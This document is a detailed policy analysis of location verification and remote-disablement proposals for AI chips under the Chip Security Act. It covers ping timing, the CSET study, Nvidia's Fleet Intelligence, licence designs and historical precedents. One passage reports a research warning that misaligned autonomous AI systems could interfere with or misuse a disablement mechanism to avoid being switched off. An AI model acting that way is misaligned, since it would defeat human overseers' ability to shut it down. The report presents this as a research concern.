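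If checks increased sales as much as the letter says, chipmakers should benefit most, yet their trade association strongly opposes the bill. They may doubt that BIS would ease licensing in return. The Congressional Budget Office expected BIS to refuse more licences because of the bill. BIS's slowness also has causes that location checks would not fix. A Bloomberg article from April 2026 blamed staff shortages, licensing bottlenecks and changing policy for delays in the administration's plans to expand chip exports, according to CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026).

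Under the new licence requirement for companies in South-East Asia and Brazil, BIS could show that supporters are right by approving applications faster from buyers whose chips regularly confirm their location. The reseller Richard Rudometkin's comments on Fleet Intelligence suggest that some sellers would welcome that. Cotton and Huizenga described the prospect more cautiously than the six companies did, writing that "no tool is foolproof" but that new methods would help American companies "open new markets".

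### Where supporters disagree

Supporters disagree on how much the chips should change. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, told Reuters in May 2025 that there was strong support for making companies "build location-tracking into" their AI chips. CAIS Action Fund wants a software update that uses the chips' existing security hardware. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds software-only checks feasible and relatively cheap, but argues that they would work better alongside a central registry of chips.

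Researchers also disagree with the bill's drafters about what should count as a check. CSET would let companies use any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, but finds that only physical inspections and pings currently qualify. That standard excludes video inspections, inventory software and, presumably, the signed company statements that the recent drafts allow.

The sharpest division is over remote disablement. CAIS Action Fund says it does not want kill switches, but Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up even before Huizenga introduced it. He still plans to propose operating licences in the new year. He has treated location checks and a start-up lock as separate measures and acknowledged that the lock would be harder to build. Even so, his plans give foreign buyers good reason to question assurances that location checks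 will never lead to disablement.

Supporters have said much less about whether location checks should remain an American rule or become part of an international agreement. The sponsors and CAIS Action Fund present them as a way to enforce US export controls. The United States would still need some help from other countries, because pings work best from nearby servers. The American Security Fund and GeoComply would put these servers in "friendly jurisdictions", for example using one in Singapore to check chips in Malaysia.

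## Whether location checks need a new control in the chip

Recent AI chips already have the security hardware for a rough location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The check can show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but it can't tell two neighbouring data centres apart. Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that estimates where its chips are, and on 30 November 2026 it said that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. It is now hard for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible, although a check meant to withstand tampering by a foreign government's laboratories might still need better-protected chips.

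### Timing a reply

Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from somewhere close. A check based on this fact, often called a "ping", has four steps:

1. A "landmark server" at a known place generates a random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip.
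4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signature shows that the right chip answered. The challenge has to be random because otherwise someone could prepare the answer in advance. The maximum distance follows from

$$d \le \frac{v\,(T - p)}{2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the server and the chip, $T$ is the round-trip time, $p$ is the time the chip spends processing the challenge, and $v$ is the speed of the signal. In optical fibre $v$ is about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The formula divides by two because the signal has to go there and back.

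Suppose a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 6 ms. Even if the chip signed instantly, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away in southern China, would take at least 26 ms to reply. The 6 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or eastern Sumatra.

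The safe choice is for the server to subtract only the shortest processing time the chip could need, or nothing at all. If it subtracts 2 ms for a signature that took only 1 ms, the distance limit comes out 100 km too short. The assumed signal speed needs similar care, because signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km per second, much faster than through fibre. At that higher speed, the 6 ms reply puts the chip within 900 km, and a reply from Shenzhen would take at least about 17 ms, so the check still easily rules out Shenzhen.

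A slow reply proves much less. If the chip answers after 40 ms, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km of the server, including Shenzhen, but it may still be in Kuala Lumpur. Congestion, a busy computer or a roundabout cable route could explain the delay. These only add time, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If the best of a hundred attempts takes 9 ms, the chip was within 900 km. A second landmark server elsewhere would narrow the area, because the chip has to be within both limits.

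A ping can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald likewise says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than its intended buyer. This suits the 2026 versions of the Chip Security Act, which only require a check to detect whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

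Geography determines where the landmark servers have to be. In the example, a reply rules out a place if it arrives within 1 ms for every 100 km between that place and the server. The server in Singapore has a generous margin, since even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, which allows 20 ms. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server in Hanoi would need an answer within 1.4 ms to show that a chip there was still in Vietnam. The server in Singapore could never show this, because its signal takes longer to reach Hanoi than Hainan.

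### What the chip has to contribute

Most of the check takes place outside the chip. The chip has to hold a key that nobody else has and use it to sign a number it has just received. Ordinary attestation already requires both, since a request for an attestation report normally includes a random number so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. A location check adds the clock, the landmark servers and a record of where each chip is supposed to be.

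IAPS expected software alone to be enough for location checks. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also concludes that new hardware is unnecessary, because the chips can already communicate and would need only a firmware update. Transformer reports a demonstration on existing H100 chips. IAPS found timing much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and Transformer points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls.

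Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are less optimistic. They expect remote location checks to involve newly made chips, or a second processor added next to existing ones, and to need better protection against tampering. Their main worry is that someone could extract a chip's private key, because a correctly signed reply would then no longer show where that chip was.

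Tee and Happel share this worry in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* and suggest doing without the key. They would instead identify each GPU by a "fingerprint" of its hardware, and their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Such tests cannot establish that the fingerprints are distinctive enough for a large fleet. If one comparison in 10,000 produced a false match, a trial with a few dozen GPUs would probably not reveal it, but each GPU in a fleet of 100,000 would falsely match about ten others.

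These researchers disagree about hardware largely because they have different cheaters in mind. Scher and Thiergart consider a treaty under which governments check on each other and well-resourced states try to evade the checks. IAPS was writing about export enforcement, where the cheater is more often a reseller or a shell company. A Malaysian reseller trying to move a few crates of GPUs quickly is unlikely to have a laboratory that can extract their keys. A Chinese state laboratory might be able to extract them, but it would have to repeat the work for every chip because each has a different key.

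### What the CSET study found

The fullest comparison of methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability.

| Method | How it works | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends chips to an inspector | No |
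| Video inspection | An inspector views the chips remotely | No |
| Inventory software | A program keeps a list of the owner's chips | No |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver picks up GPS signals | No |
| Network topology | An estimate from the networks the chip connects to | No |
| Ping | A server times signals to and from the chip | Yes |

Feldgoise told Tavenner that all five rejected methods fall short on security and that some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability. A method can meet the criteria and still be fallible, as the replicas in the Super Micro case showed for physical inspections.

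CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, which took the figure from a report by Tech Times. In the formula, 32 km corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. A Malaysian neocloud could therefore sell its GPUs to a competitor across town without changing the result. This would have been a serious weakness under the bills of May 2025, but it matters much less for checking whether the chip is in China.

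The CSET researchers expect location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". In all of CSET's more than 10 million simulated scenarios, pings did at least as well per dollar as inspections, partly because every additional site needs another visit, while the same servers can check many more chips. But the scenarios all come from one model and share its assumptions about how pings and inspections work.

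IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The two assessments may not conflict, because a few servers and some software could be cheap, while BIS or the chipmakers might spend far more on keeping records of millions of chips and following up on those that fail to respond.

The study also sets out how a system should be run:

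- BIS should at first let each company choose its own method, so that industry can develop and test several. After the trial period BIS could require the best ones or keep the choice open.
- A single body should know where every chip is supposed to be and report the ones that are elsewhere, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.
- A third party certified by BIS should run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

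The second recommendation addresses an ordinary commercial problem. When a GPU is sold by a distributor to a reseller and then to a neocloud, each company might assume that another is responsible for checking it. The third recommendation is awkward for Nvidia because its own system relies on its servers.

The authors expect pings to help enforcement in two ways. The pings would give BIS leads, adding to the trade data, intelligence, industry tips and overseas visits it uses now, and would force smugglers to spend money on evasion. The aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings, since Feldgoise thinks preventing all smuggling is impossible.

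The authors nevertheless warn that location checks have "significant shortcomings", which they think the debate has neglected. According to Voltgrid, one is that a well-resourced adversary might make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. A passed location check is therefore more reliable for an ordinary cloud company than for a buyer backed by a foreign state. Supporters who call the technology proven rarely make that distinction.

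### Nvidia's optional software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025, seven months after Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Its blog post described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres save power, find overheating GPUs and replace failing parts. The post did not mention smuggling, and it mentioned location only to explain that customers could view their GPUs by "compute zones", or groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location.

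Nvidia told Wccftech that the service included location verification technology that could indicate which country a chip was operating in, and that the company had already demonstrated this privately. According to PC Guide, which cites Reuters, the software estimates location from the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. Such lookups usually get the country right but are much less reliable about the city. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

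According to Nvidia's later post on the general release of Fleet Intelligence, the program on each server, called an agent, sends data out of the data centre to a service that Nvidia runs. Besides the signed measurements, this includes data about the server, the GPUs and the links between them, such as power use, temperature, utilisation and errors. The customer sees the results on Nvidia's web portal. The attestation checks run daily or on request. Nvidia also says it will continuously gather anonymous data about faults across all the GPUs in the system to help it predict failures.

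Nvidia has published the agent's source code, and customers can save a sample of its output on their own machines to see what it collects. This lets them check most of Nvidia's claims about the agent, but not what Nvidia does with the data.

Nvidia wrote in its December 2025 post that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It also told CNBC that the software only sent it data and gave it no way to act on a customer's system. The denial of a kill switch fits the published design, since the agent only reads data. The denial of "hardware tracking technology" is accurate but narrow. An Nvidia GPU has no part that determines its own position, but its factory key lets Nvidia link a location estimate to that particular chip.

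Nvidia doesn't explain in either post how it combines the timing with the signature. In the four-step method, the server times the signed reply, so the distance limit applies to the chip that holds the key. If Nvidia instead timed ordinary traffic from the agent and checked the GPU's signature separately, the timing would show only where the agent was running. Both designs would give the same answer for an honest customer, but the second would provide much weaker evidence of where a dishonest customer's chip is.

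The signature is also missing for H100s, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest. Nvidia may not have built the feature for older chips, in which case a software update could add it. A missing root of trust is very unlikely to be the cause, because the H100 already supports attestation for confidential computing.

As TechSpot noted at the time, someone who plans to smuggle a GPU will not install an optional location-checking tool. The tool could still help an honest owner show that its chips had not moved, or discover that an employee had sold some.

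### What Nvidia told Bill Foster

Foster says Nvidia staff told him in private talks that they thought the bill's requirements were achievable. MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia did not comment on it. The magazine had already asked the company about Fleet Intelligence in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

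The account is the recollection of one participant, who strongly supports the bill, and it does not make clear what the staff thought they could do. The bill would allow anything from inspections to pings, and Nvidia already inspects customers' sites, so agreeing that it could comply in the easiest way would have committed the company to very little. But Foster was talking about technical safeguards, which makes it more likely that the staff meant some kind of signal from the chip.

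Nvidia's actions since 2025 support Foster better than anyone's memory of a conversation. Bot Mutiny notes the magazine's view that the private remark goes further than anything the company has said publicly. But Nvidia had told Wccftech a year earlier that it had built and demonstrated location verification. Nvidia has still not publicly admitted that such technology could meet the bill's requirements, and the remark would add that admission.

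### The rule for foreign neoclouds

The day before House members questioned Jensen Huang for more than 11 hours, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The company called it a tool to "combat smuggling and diversion". Bloomberg described the wider set of measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

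| | As announced in December 2025 | For non-US neoclouds under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to install it | The customer | Nvidia |
| Stated purpose | Keeping GPUs running efficiently | Verifying identity and location for BIS audits |
| Effect on the chip | None; the agent only reads data | Nvidia has announced no change |
| Who receives the data | The customer and Nvidia | The customer and Nvidia, with identity and location available for BIS audits |

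According to the announcement, the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has not said how many of its chips are in use, so outsiders cannot work out what share that is. The company says it also drew on its experience of running hundreds of thousands of GPUs for its own cloud service. The 100,000 figure does show that the software runs in many working data centres. But those customers chose to install it, so their experience is little evidence of how it performs when an owner wants to deceive it.

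The rule applies to one type of company, whereas the Chip Security Act would apply to exported chips regardless of owner. Nvidia's announcement does not include American cloud companies with data centres abroad, or foreign universities, banks or government agencies that buy GPUs for their own use. A smuggler could avoid the rule by posing as one of these buyers. Nvidia also has not said which generations of chip the rule covers. If it covers the H100, Nvidia would need to add attestation before it could get signed proof of those chips' identity.

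Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment, so its practice now resembles the combination of remote checks and inspections that CSET recommends. The main difference is that Nvidia still runs the servers and decides who has to take part.

### What Huang told the Senate

On 3 December, Huang described Fleet Intelligence to the Senate Banking Committee as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A year earlier, Nvidia had declined to say whether it could do this. Huang added that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government would have to work together. The written statement does not explain how the tool finds a chip or mention the Chip Security Act.

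When Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, questioned him, Huang conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Supporters of the bill had pressed Nvidia on this point for more than a year. Huang blamed the length of the supply chain, telling Scott that there were "sources of leakages" between Nvidia and the data centres, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

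That explanation is a good argument for CSET's proposal that one body keep track of each chip through every resale. It also exposes a gap in Nvidia's rule. If a chip disappears between the computer maker and the neocloud, the neocloud cannot enrol it in Fleet Intelligence. To notice the loss, someone would have to compare the list of chips Nvidia made with the list of chips enrolled, and Nvidia has not said that it will do this.

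Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, raised the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the Commerce Department had put on an export-control list. She said Huang had claimed that Nvidia "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, some of which had since reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data-centre project. Huang said in a written statement that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating. If the reports are right, the case shows that a single count is not enough, since daily checks would at least have shown when the chips stopped responding from Megaspeed's data centres.

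### Where this leaves the two sides

Supporters of location checks are mostly right that the checks are feasible. Nvidia already estimates which country a chip is in, including for chips it has already sold, and trusts the results enough to offer them for government audits. The trade association's phrase "potentially infeasible" no longer describes a basic check on Nvidia's recent chips. Hoefer, who works in government relations in Washington, has called the idea that hardware "can be pinned down with a map" an illusion. That criticism applies to a system that claims to find the exact building, but an export-control official only needs to know the country to tell whether a GPU has left Malaysia for China.

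In July 2025 the associations asked for trials in which people try to fake a chip's location, and nothing Nvidia has announced meets that request. Until someone publishes such trials, claims that the technology is "proven" are also too strong. It is unclear how soon AMD and other chipmakers could match Nvidia, which could adapt an attestation service and a monitoring system it had already built.

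The case for new hardware is weak if the aim is to catch ordinary smuggling, because a ping-based location check can use the key that chipmakers already put in the chip to reassure customers. A promise that today's chips could resist an attack by a state laboratory would be harder to defend. Better protection for the key would help against such an attack without giving the government any new power over the chip, and it would also benefit customers who use confidential computing.

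Nvidia's rule gives the industry a new argument, that Congress need not require what the largest chipmaker already does. Supporters of a requirement can reply that Nvidia chose which customers to cover and could change its mind. Its rule also does not bind its competitors, so a buyer could avoid the check by ordering from one of them. The Act would apply to every American designer of the covered chips.

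In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, defended software features that were optional and under the user's control. Fleet Intelligence still meets that description for an American customer, who can decline to install it. It is no longer optional for a neocloud in Malaysia, and Nvidia has not said whether the neocloud may limit what the software's agent sends. The neocloud can still read the agent's source code and see its own data, and Nvidia cannot use the agent to stop the neocloud's GPUs. The tool remains outside Reber's definition of a hardware backdoor, but only because it is software that cannot disable anything.

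## Whether remote disablement would make chips less secure

Nvidia's location software can report where a chip is but cannot disable it. Nvidia argues that if chips could be disabled remotely, attackers would eventually gain that power. The published designs mostly avoid a command that a hacker could send to switch off every chip at once. Instead, chips would stop working when their licences expired. But if the licensing authority went offline for long enough, hospitals and cloud companies would lose the use of their chips along with smugglers. Sharing control among several governments would reduce that risk, though some governments could still stop computers in other countries.

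### Three designs

The simplest design is a licence that the chip has to renew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. Each licence is a small file that lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles. A regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware checks the signature. Petrie's example allows $10^{15}$ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use up the licence in just under a week and then halt until its owner supplied another.

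Petrie would rather not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they have a commercial interest in the decision, but chipmakers could deliver the licences from their existing servers. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes letting either the manufacturer or a regulator renew licences. A data centre without internet access could use another machine to request licences by email. If the regulator failed, chips could run on licences they had already stored.

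A second design locks the chip when nobody can confirm its location. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that restrict their own operation in a country under export controls, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests using licences to enforce such limits. The operator of the landmark servers would presumably sign the confirmation. An attacker could then stop chips without stealing any key, by flooding those servers with traffic until they could not answer. Ordinary network congestion could also lock an honest owner's chip, especially near the Chinese border, where a chip has very little time to reply. O'Gara and colleagues list such false alarms among the unsolved problems.

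*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes the third design, which spreads thousands of small licensing circuits across a chip. The authority keeps the private key, and the manufacturer builds the public key permanently into the circuits. Each circuit's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A chip that restarted while the authority was offline would therefore stay off until the authority came back, even if the chip had received a licence the day before.

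| Design | Who holds the signing key | If the network or the authority fails | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable licence in firmware | A regulator or the manufacturer | The chip runs until its stored licences are used up | Near-term if built on existing security features; needs research to withstand determined attackers |
| Location lock | Probably the operator of the landmark servers | The chip stops when its last confirmation lapses | Timing check near-term; disablement needs research |
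| Off-switches across the chip | An authority outside the chip | The chip stops when its allowance runs out or when it restarts | Needs research |

Ansari classes a mechanism as needing research if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari doubts that the off-switches would be as small as Petrie hopes, because protection against voltage tampering and similar attacks takes up space. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept for the firmware licence would take three months and a sturdier version six, but noted that chipmakers publish too little about their chips for a reliable estimate.

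### Nvidia's "single point of failure"

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that kill switches "create single points of failure". With a licence, what fails depends on what the attacker does.

A thief who stole the authority's private key could sign unlimited licences. This would defeat the export control by letting smuggled chips work again, but it would not stop the hospital's chips or directly harm any other honest owner. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. A licensed chip is more like a car that needs a new code every week. Someone who stole the code generator could keep driving but could not stop anyone else's car.

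An attacker would have to block renewals to stop chips. They could do this by taking the authority offline or by changing its records so that it turned away honest owners. In the 2025 design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the authority could not switch to a new key if every copy of the private key were destroyed. Petrie accepts that the chips would then be permanently disabled. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips.

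A firmware licence would be easier to fix, since the chipmaker could issue an update containing a new public key. But anyone with the chipmaker's own firmware key could then override the regulator. That key is already a central weakness, because someone who stole it today could write firmware that stops a chip, although they would still have to get the firmware installed.

Spreading the off-switches across the chip does little to reduce these risks, because all the circuits still depend on the same authority. It does protect against a smuggler with a laboratory, who would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the ones beside them. A design mistake repeated in every circuit could also disable legitimate owners' chips, though Petrie thinks ordinary chip testing can control that risk.

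Nvidia is right that a licence would create a central point of failure, though a stolen key would not be the "gift to hackers" that its post describes. Accidents may be a bigger worry than attacks. In December 2018, tens of millions of people on O2's network in Britain lost mobile data for about a day because a certificate had expired in Ericsson's network software.

### A ten-day outage

Suppose a hospital, a cloud company and a smuggler all have the same model of chip. Each chip holds one licence at a time, which lasts for seven days of continuous use, and the authority that issues licences goes offline for ten days.

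The hospital's chips are two days into their licences when the ten-day outage begins. They run for five more days and are idle for the last five. If a power cut restarts the server on the first day, the off-switch design keeps those chips off for the remaining nine days.

The cloud company has 10,000 chips with renewal dates spread evenly over the week. About 1,430 of them stop each day, and after seven days none are running. Over the ten-day outage, the company loses 65,000 of the 100,000 chip-days of computing it would normally get.

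If a smuggler moves 500 chips to Shenzhen and the licensing authority finds out just before it goes offline, the outage makes no difference to the smuggler, because the authority would not have renewed those chips' licences anyway. If the authority does not find out, the outage stops the smuggler's chips on the same schedule as everyone else's.

Longer licences would spare the hospital and the cloud company, but they would also give the smuggler more time. If $L$ is the length of a licence and $D$ the length of the outage, and owners renew only when a licence runs out, an honest owner's chip stands idle on average for

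$$\frac{D^2}{2L}\ \text{ if } D \le L, \qquad D - \frac{L}{2}\ \text{ if } D > L.$$

For the ten-day outage this gives:

| Licence length | Longest a diverted chip can run after the authority decides to stop it | Honest owners' chips stopped by the end of the outage | Average idle time per honest owner's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | All | 9.5 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | All | 6.5 days |
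| 30 days | 30 days | One in three | 1.7 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | One in nine | 0.6 days |

Storing spare licences runs into the same problem, because a chip that receives no new licence has no way to distinguish an outage from a refusal. Ten days of spare licences would get a hospital through the outage, but they would also give a smuggler ten more days of computing. In the 2024 paper, Petrie worries about owners stockpiling licences and suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old ones before issuing more. That rule would also prevent hospitals from keeping spares for an outage.

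The authority could issue 90-day licences to hospitals and seven-day licences to buyers in countries with a smuggling problem. This would help, but a smuggler could get the longer licence by setting up a front company that posed as a hospital.

Existing chips may be unable to use short licences. The firmware design could record each licence in spare fuses to stop owners reusing it, but Petrie guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of fuse bits free. If each licence uses one bit, a chip with 100 free bits needs licences lasting at least 18 days to run continuously for five years. The alternative is to require fresh approval each time the chip starts, which makes restarts during an outage dangerous again.

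CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) says that licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability". How well this claim holds also depends on the licence's length. It is fair for a 90-day licence, but with a one-day licence the issuer could stop any chip within a day by not renewing its licence.

### Government access that outsiders have used

The best-known evidence that others can end up using access built for governments comes from telephone networks. Many countries require phone companies to be able to intercept calls for the police. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used interception functions in Vodafone's Greek network equipment to listen to the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. The Greek government disclosed the case in 2006, and the country's communications-privacy regulator fined Vodafone.

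The United States had a similar problem. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. Among other things, the hackers had copied information subject to court-ordered law-enforcement requests. The agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers got in through the interception systems, so this case is weaker evidence than the Greek one that such systems give hackers a way in.

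Both cases involved spying. An interception system lets an intruder listen unnoticed for months, whereas a licence gives nobody access to the data on a chip. An attacker who blocked renewals would also be found out as soon as chips began to stop. The institutions are more comparable than the technology. Phone companies had legal duties and plenty of money and still failed to keep capable intruders out. A licence authority would probably attract similar intruders, especially in wartime, when a government might want to stop an enemy's data centres even if everyone knew who had done it.

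Nvidia's own example, the Clipper chip, is weaker evidence that remote disablement would make chips less secure. Nvidia's post mentions flaws that researchers found in the chip. The most famous, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published in 1994, let a user keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. That is a reason to doubt that a mandated control would work, but it is not an example of outsiders taking over the control.

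A closer parallel is the smart electricity meter, which a utility can use to cut off a home's power remotely. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, who warned that an attacker might use such meters to cut off power on a large scale.

### Requiring several parties to agree

The usual reply to Nvidia is that no single authority should control the licences. In 2024 Petrie suggested that two-thirds of an approved group of regulators might have to sign each licence, and CNAS would consider having companies sign as well as governments.

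Splitting the signing authority among several parties does protect against a single stolen key or a single failed office. But a chip needs the signatures to keep running, so requiring more of them makes it easier to disable. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all had to sign every renewal, any one of them could disable the chip by refusing.

In general, if there are $n$ regulators and a renewal needs $k$ signatures, it takes $n-k+1$ refusals to stop a chip and $k$ stolen keys to forge a licence. The two numbers always add up to $n+1$, so protecting owners better against refusals means protecting the control less well against theft. With three regulators the choices are:

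| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

Requiring two signatures out of three looks like the sensible compromise. The chips would keep running if one office burned down, and a single thief or hostile government could do little alone.

Sastry and colleagues discuss shared control over large training runs, which they compare to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one person to open. They warn that such control could "concentrate enormous power in the hands of every party" with a veto. Ansari rates multi-party control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of four ratings. Nobody has built a prototype or settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

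### Slowing chips down, or acting only in emergencies

A chip without a licence could run slowly instead of stopping. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip would fall to 1% of its normal performance. This would not help the hospital much, since a scan that normally takes 30 seconds to analyse would take 50 minutes. A limit of 50% would let the hospital keep working but leave the smuggler with half the computing power.

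A more promising idea, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, is to limit only some of the chip's functions. If an expired licence slowed the links between chips, a hospital running a model on one GPU might barely notice, while someone training a large model across thousands of GPUs would be badly hampered. The cloud company would suffer too, because many of its customers need those links. Developers also keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, so the limit would probably become less effective over time.

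In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming chips could mine cryptocurrency, but it then accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit from one model. Petrie, who cites the limit as a precedent, warns in a 2024 paper that firmware licensing has the same weakness, since a single flawed release could let some owners escape the control indefinitely.

Sastry and colleagues would limit remote disablement to cases where the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and their warnings about it are almost as strong as Nvidia's. They write that hackers or "misaligned autonomous AI systems" could use the mechanism to disable computing infrastructure, causing large financial losses or even endangering people. An AI system that people wanted to switch off might therefore interfere with the mechanism or use it against them.

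Even if the authority refused licences only in emergencies, chips would still need licence renewals every week, so an outage could disable the hospital's chips. Manufacturers could avoid this by building in the mechanism but leaving it dormant, so that nobody depended on renewals in normal times. CNAS notes that governments need not use such features as soon as chips have them. The danger from a dormant mechanism would come from whoever could activate it. The Greek intruders used functions that Vodafone itself had not switched on.

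Supporters also admit that the hardware is not ready. CNAS says existing security features need strengthening before anyone relies on them against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and it warned in a December 2024 paper that rushed versions could force a hard choice between security and usability. Petrie points to a smaller difficulty, which is that a chip with distributed off-switches would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to request a licence. Operators of a secure data centre might not want to let that much unreadable data leave.

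### The political objection

Even if engineers solved all of these problems and the authority never lost a key or missed a renewal, a Malaysian cloud company would still need a foreign government's permission to keep using computers it had paid for. Ansari calls this the main objection to remote disablement and rates the idea as politically speculative, one step below its technical rating. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states that own them and has no means of switching off a reactor.

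Better engineering could make this objection stronger, because in a crisis Malaysia might get around a badly protected off-switch but not a very secure one. Shared control would help only if Malaysia and friendly countries had enough votes to keep its chips running. The United States would be very unlikely to give China that many votes in a scheme meant to stop chips reaching China, so for export controls the countries most at risk of a shutdown would probably have the least say in it.

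If rival states accepted the same limits on their own chips, the agreement would be easier to defend because each would give up something. The states would still have to agree on what a licence covers. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular AI models or approved kinds of work, which would let the signatories decide what another country's computers do as well as whether they run.

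## Whether buyers turn away from chips they suspect

Nvidia and the trade associations predict that customers who distrust a chip will buy from someone else. In earlier disputes, this happened mainly when the customer was a government or could easily get a similar product without the suspect feature. Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China fell from $4.6 billion in one quarter of early 2025 to almost nothing later that year, but US and Chinese government decisions explain most of the fall, and Chinese companies have kept trying to buy. No customer elsewhere is known to have left because of Nvidia's location software. But Nvidia announced only on 30 November 2026 that foreign neoclouds would have to use it, and its latest sales figures end five weeks earlier.

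### The Clipper chip, 1993–96

In an August 2025 blog post, NVIDIA cited the Clipper chip as proof that government access undermines users' confidence. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 for use in encrypted telephones. It scrambled calls, but two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask for both halves. AT&T agreed to put the chip in a device that customers could attach to an ordinary phone.

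Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and software companies objected. In 1994, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an advocacy group, collected more than 40,000 signatures on an electronic petition, a large number for the internet at the time. In a Time/CNN poll that year, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters told them about it.

The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper chip devices, partly to create a market, but hardly anyone outside the government bought them. AT&T also sold versions with other kinds of encryption. By 1996 the Clinton administration had stopped promoting the chip and moved on to other schemes for giving police access to encryption keys.

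This supports Nvidia's prediction, but people buy encrypted phones so that nobody else can listen, and Clipper could not guarantee that to anyone worried about the US government. A neocloud, by contrast, buys a GPU for its computing power, which a location check leaves unchanged. Clipper's critics could also easily avoid it, because AT&T itself would sell them a device without it. If the Commerce Department required location signals under the Chip Security Act, a foreign neocloud could not avoid them by choosing another American designer's chip.

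### Intel's serial number, 1999–2000

In January 1999 Intel announced that its new Pentium III processor would carry a unique serial number that software could read. Intel promoted the number as a way to make online shopping safer and to help companies keep track of their computers. No government had asked for it. Privacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called for a boycott because they feared that websites would use the number to track people across the internet.

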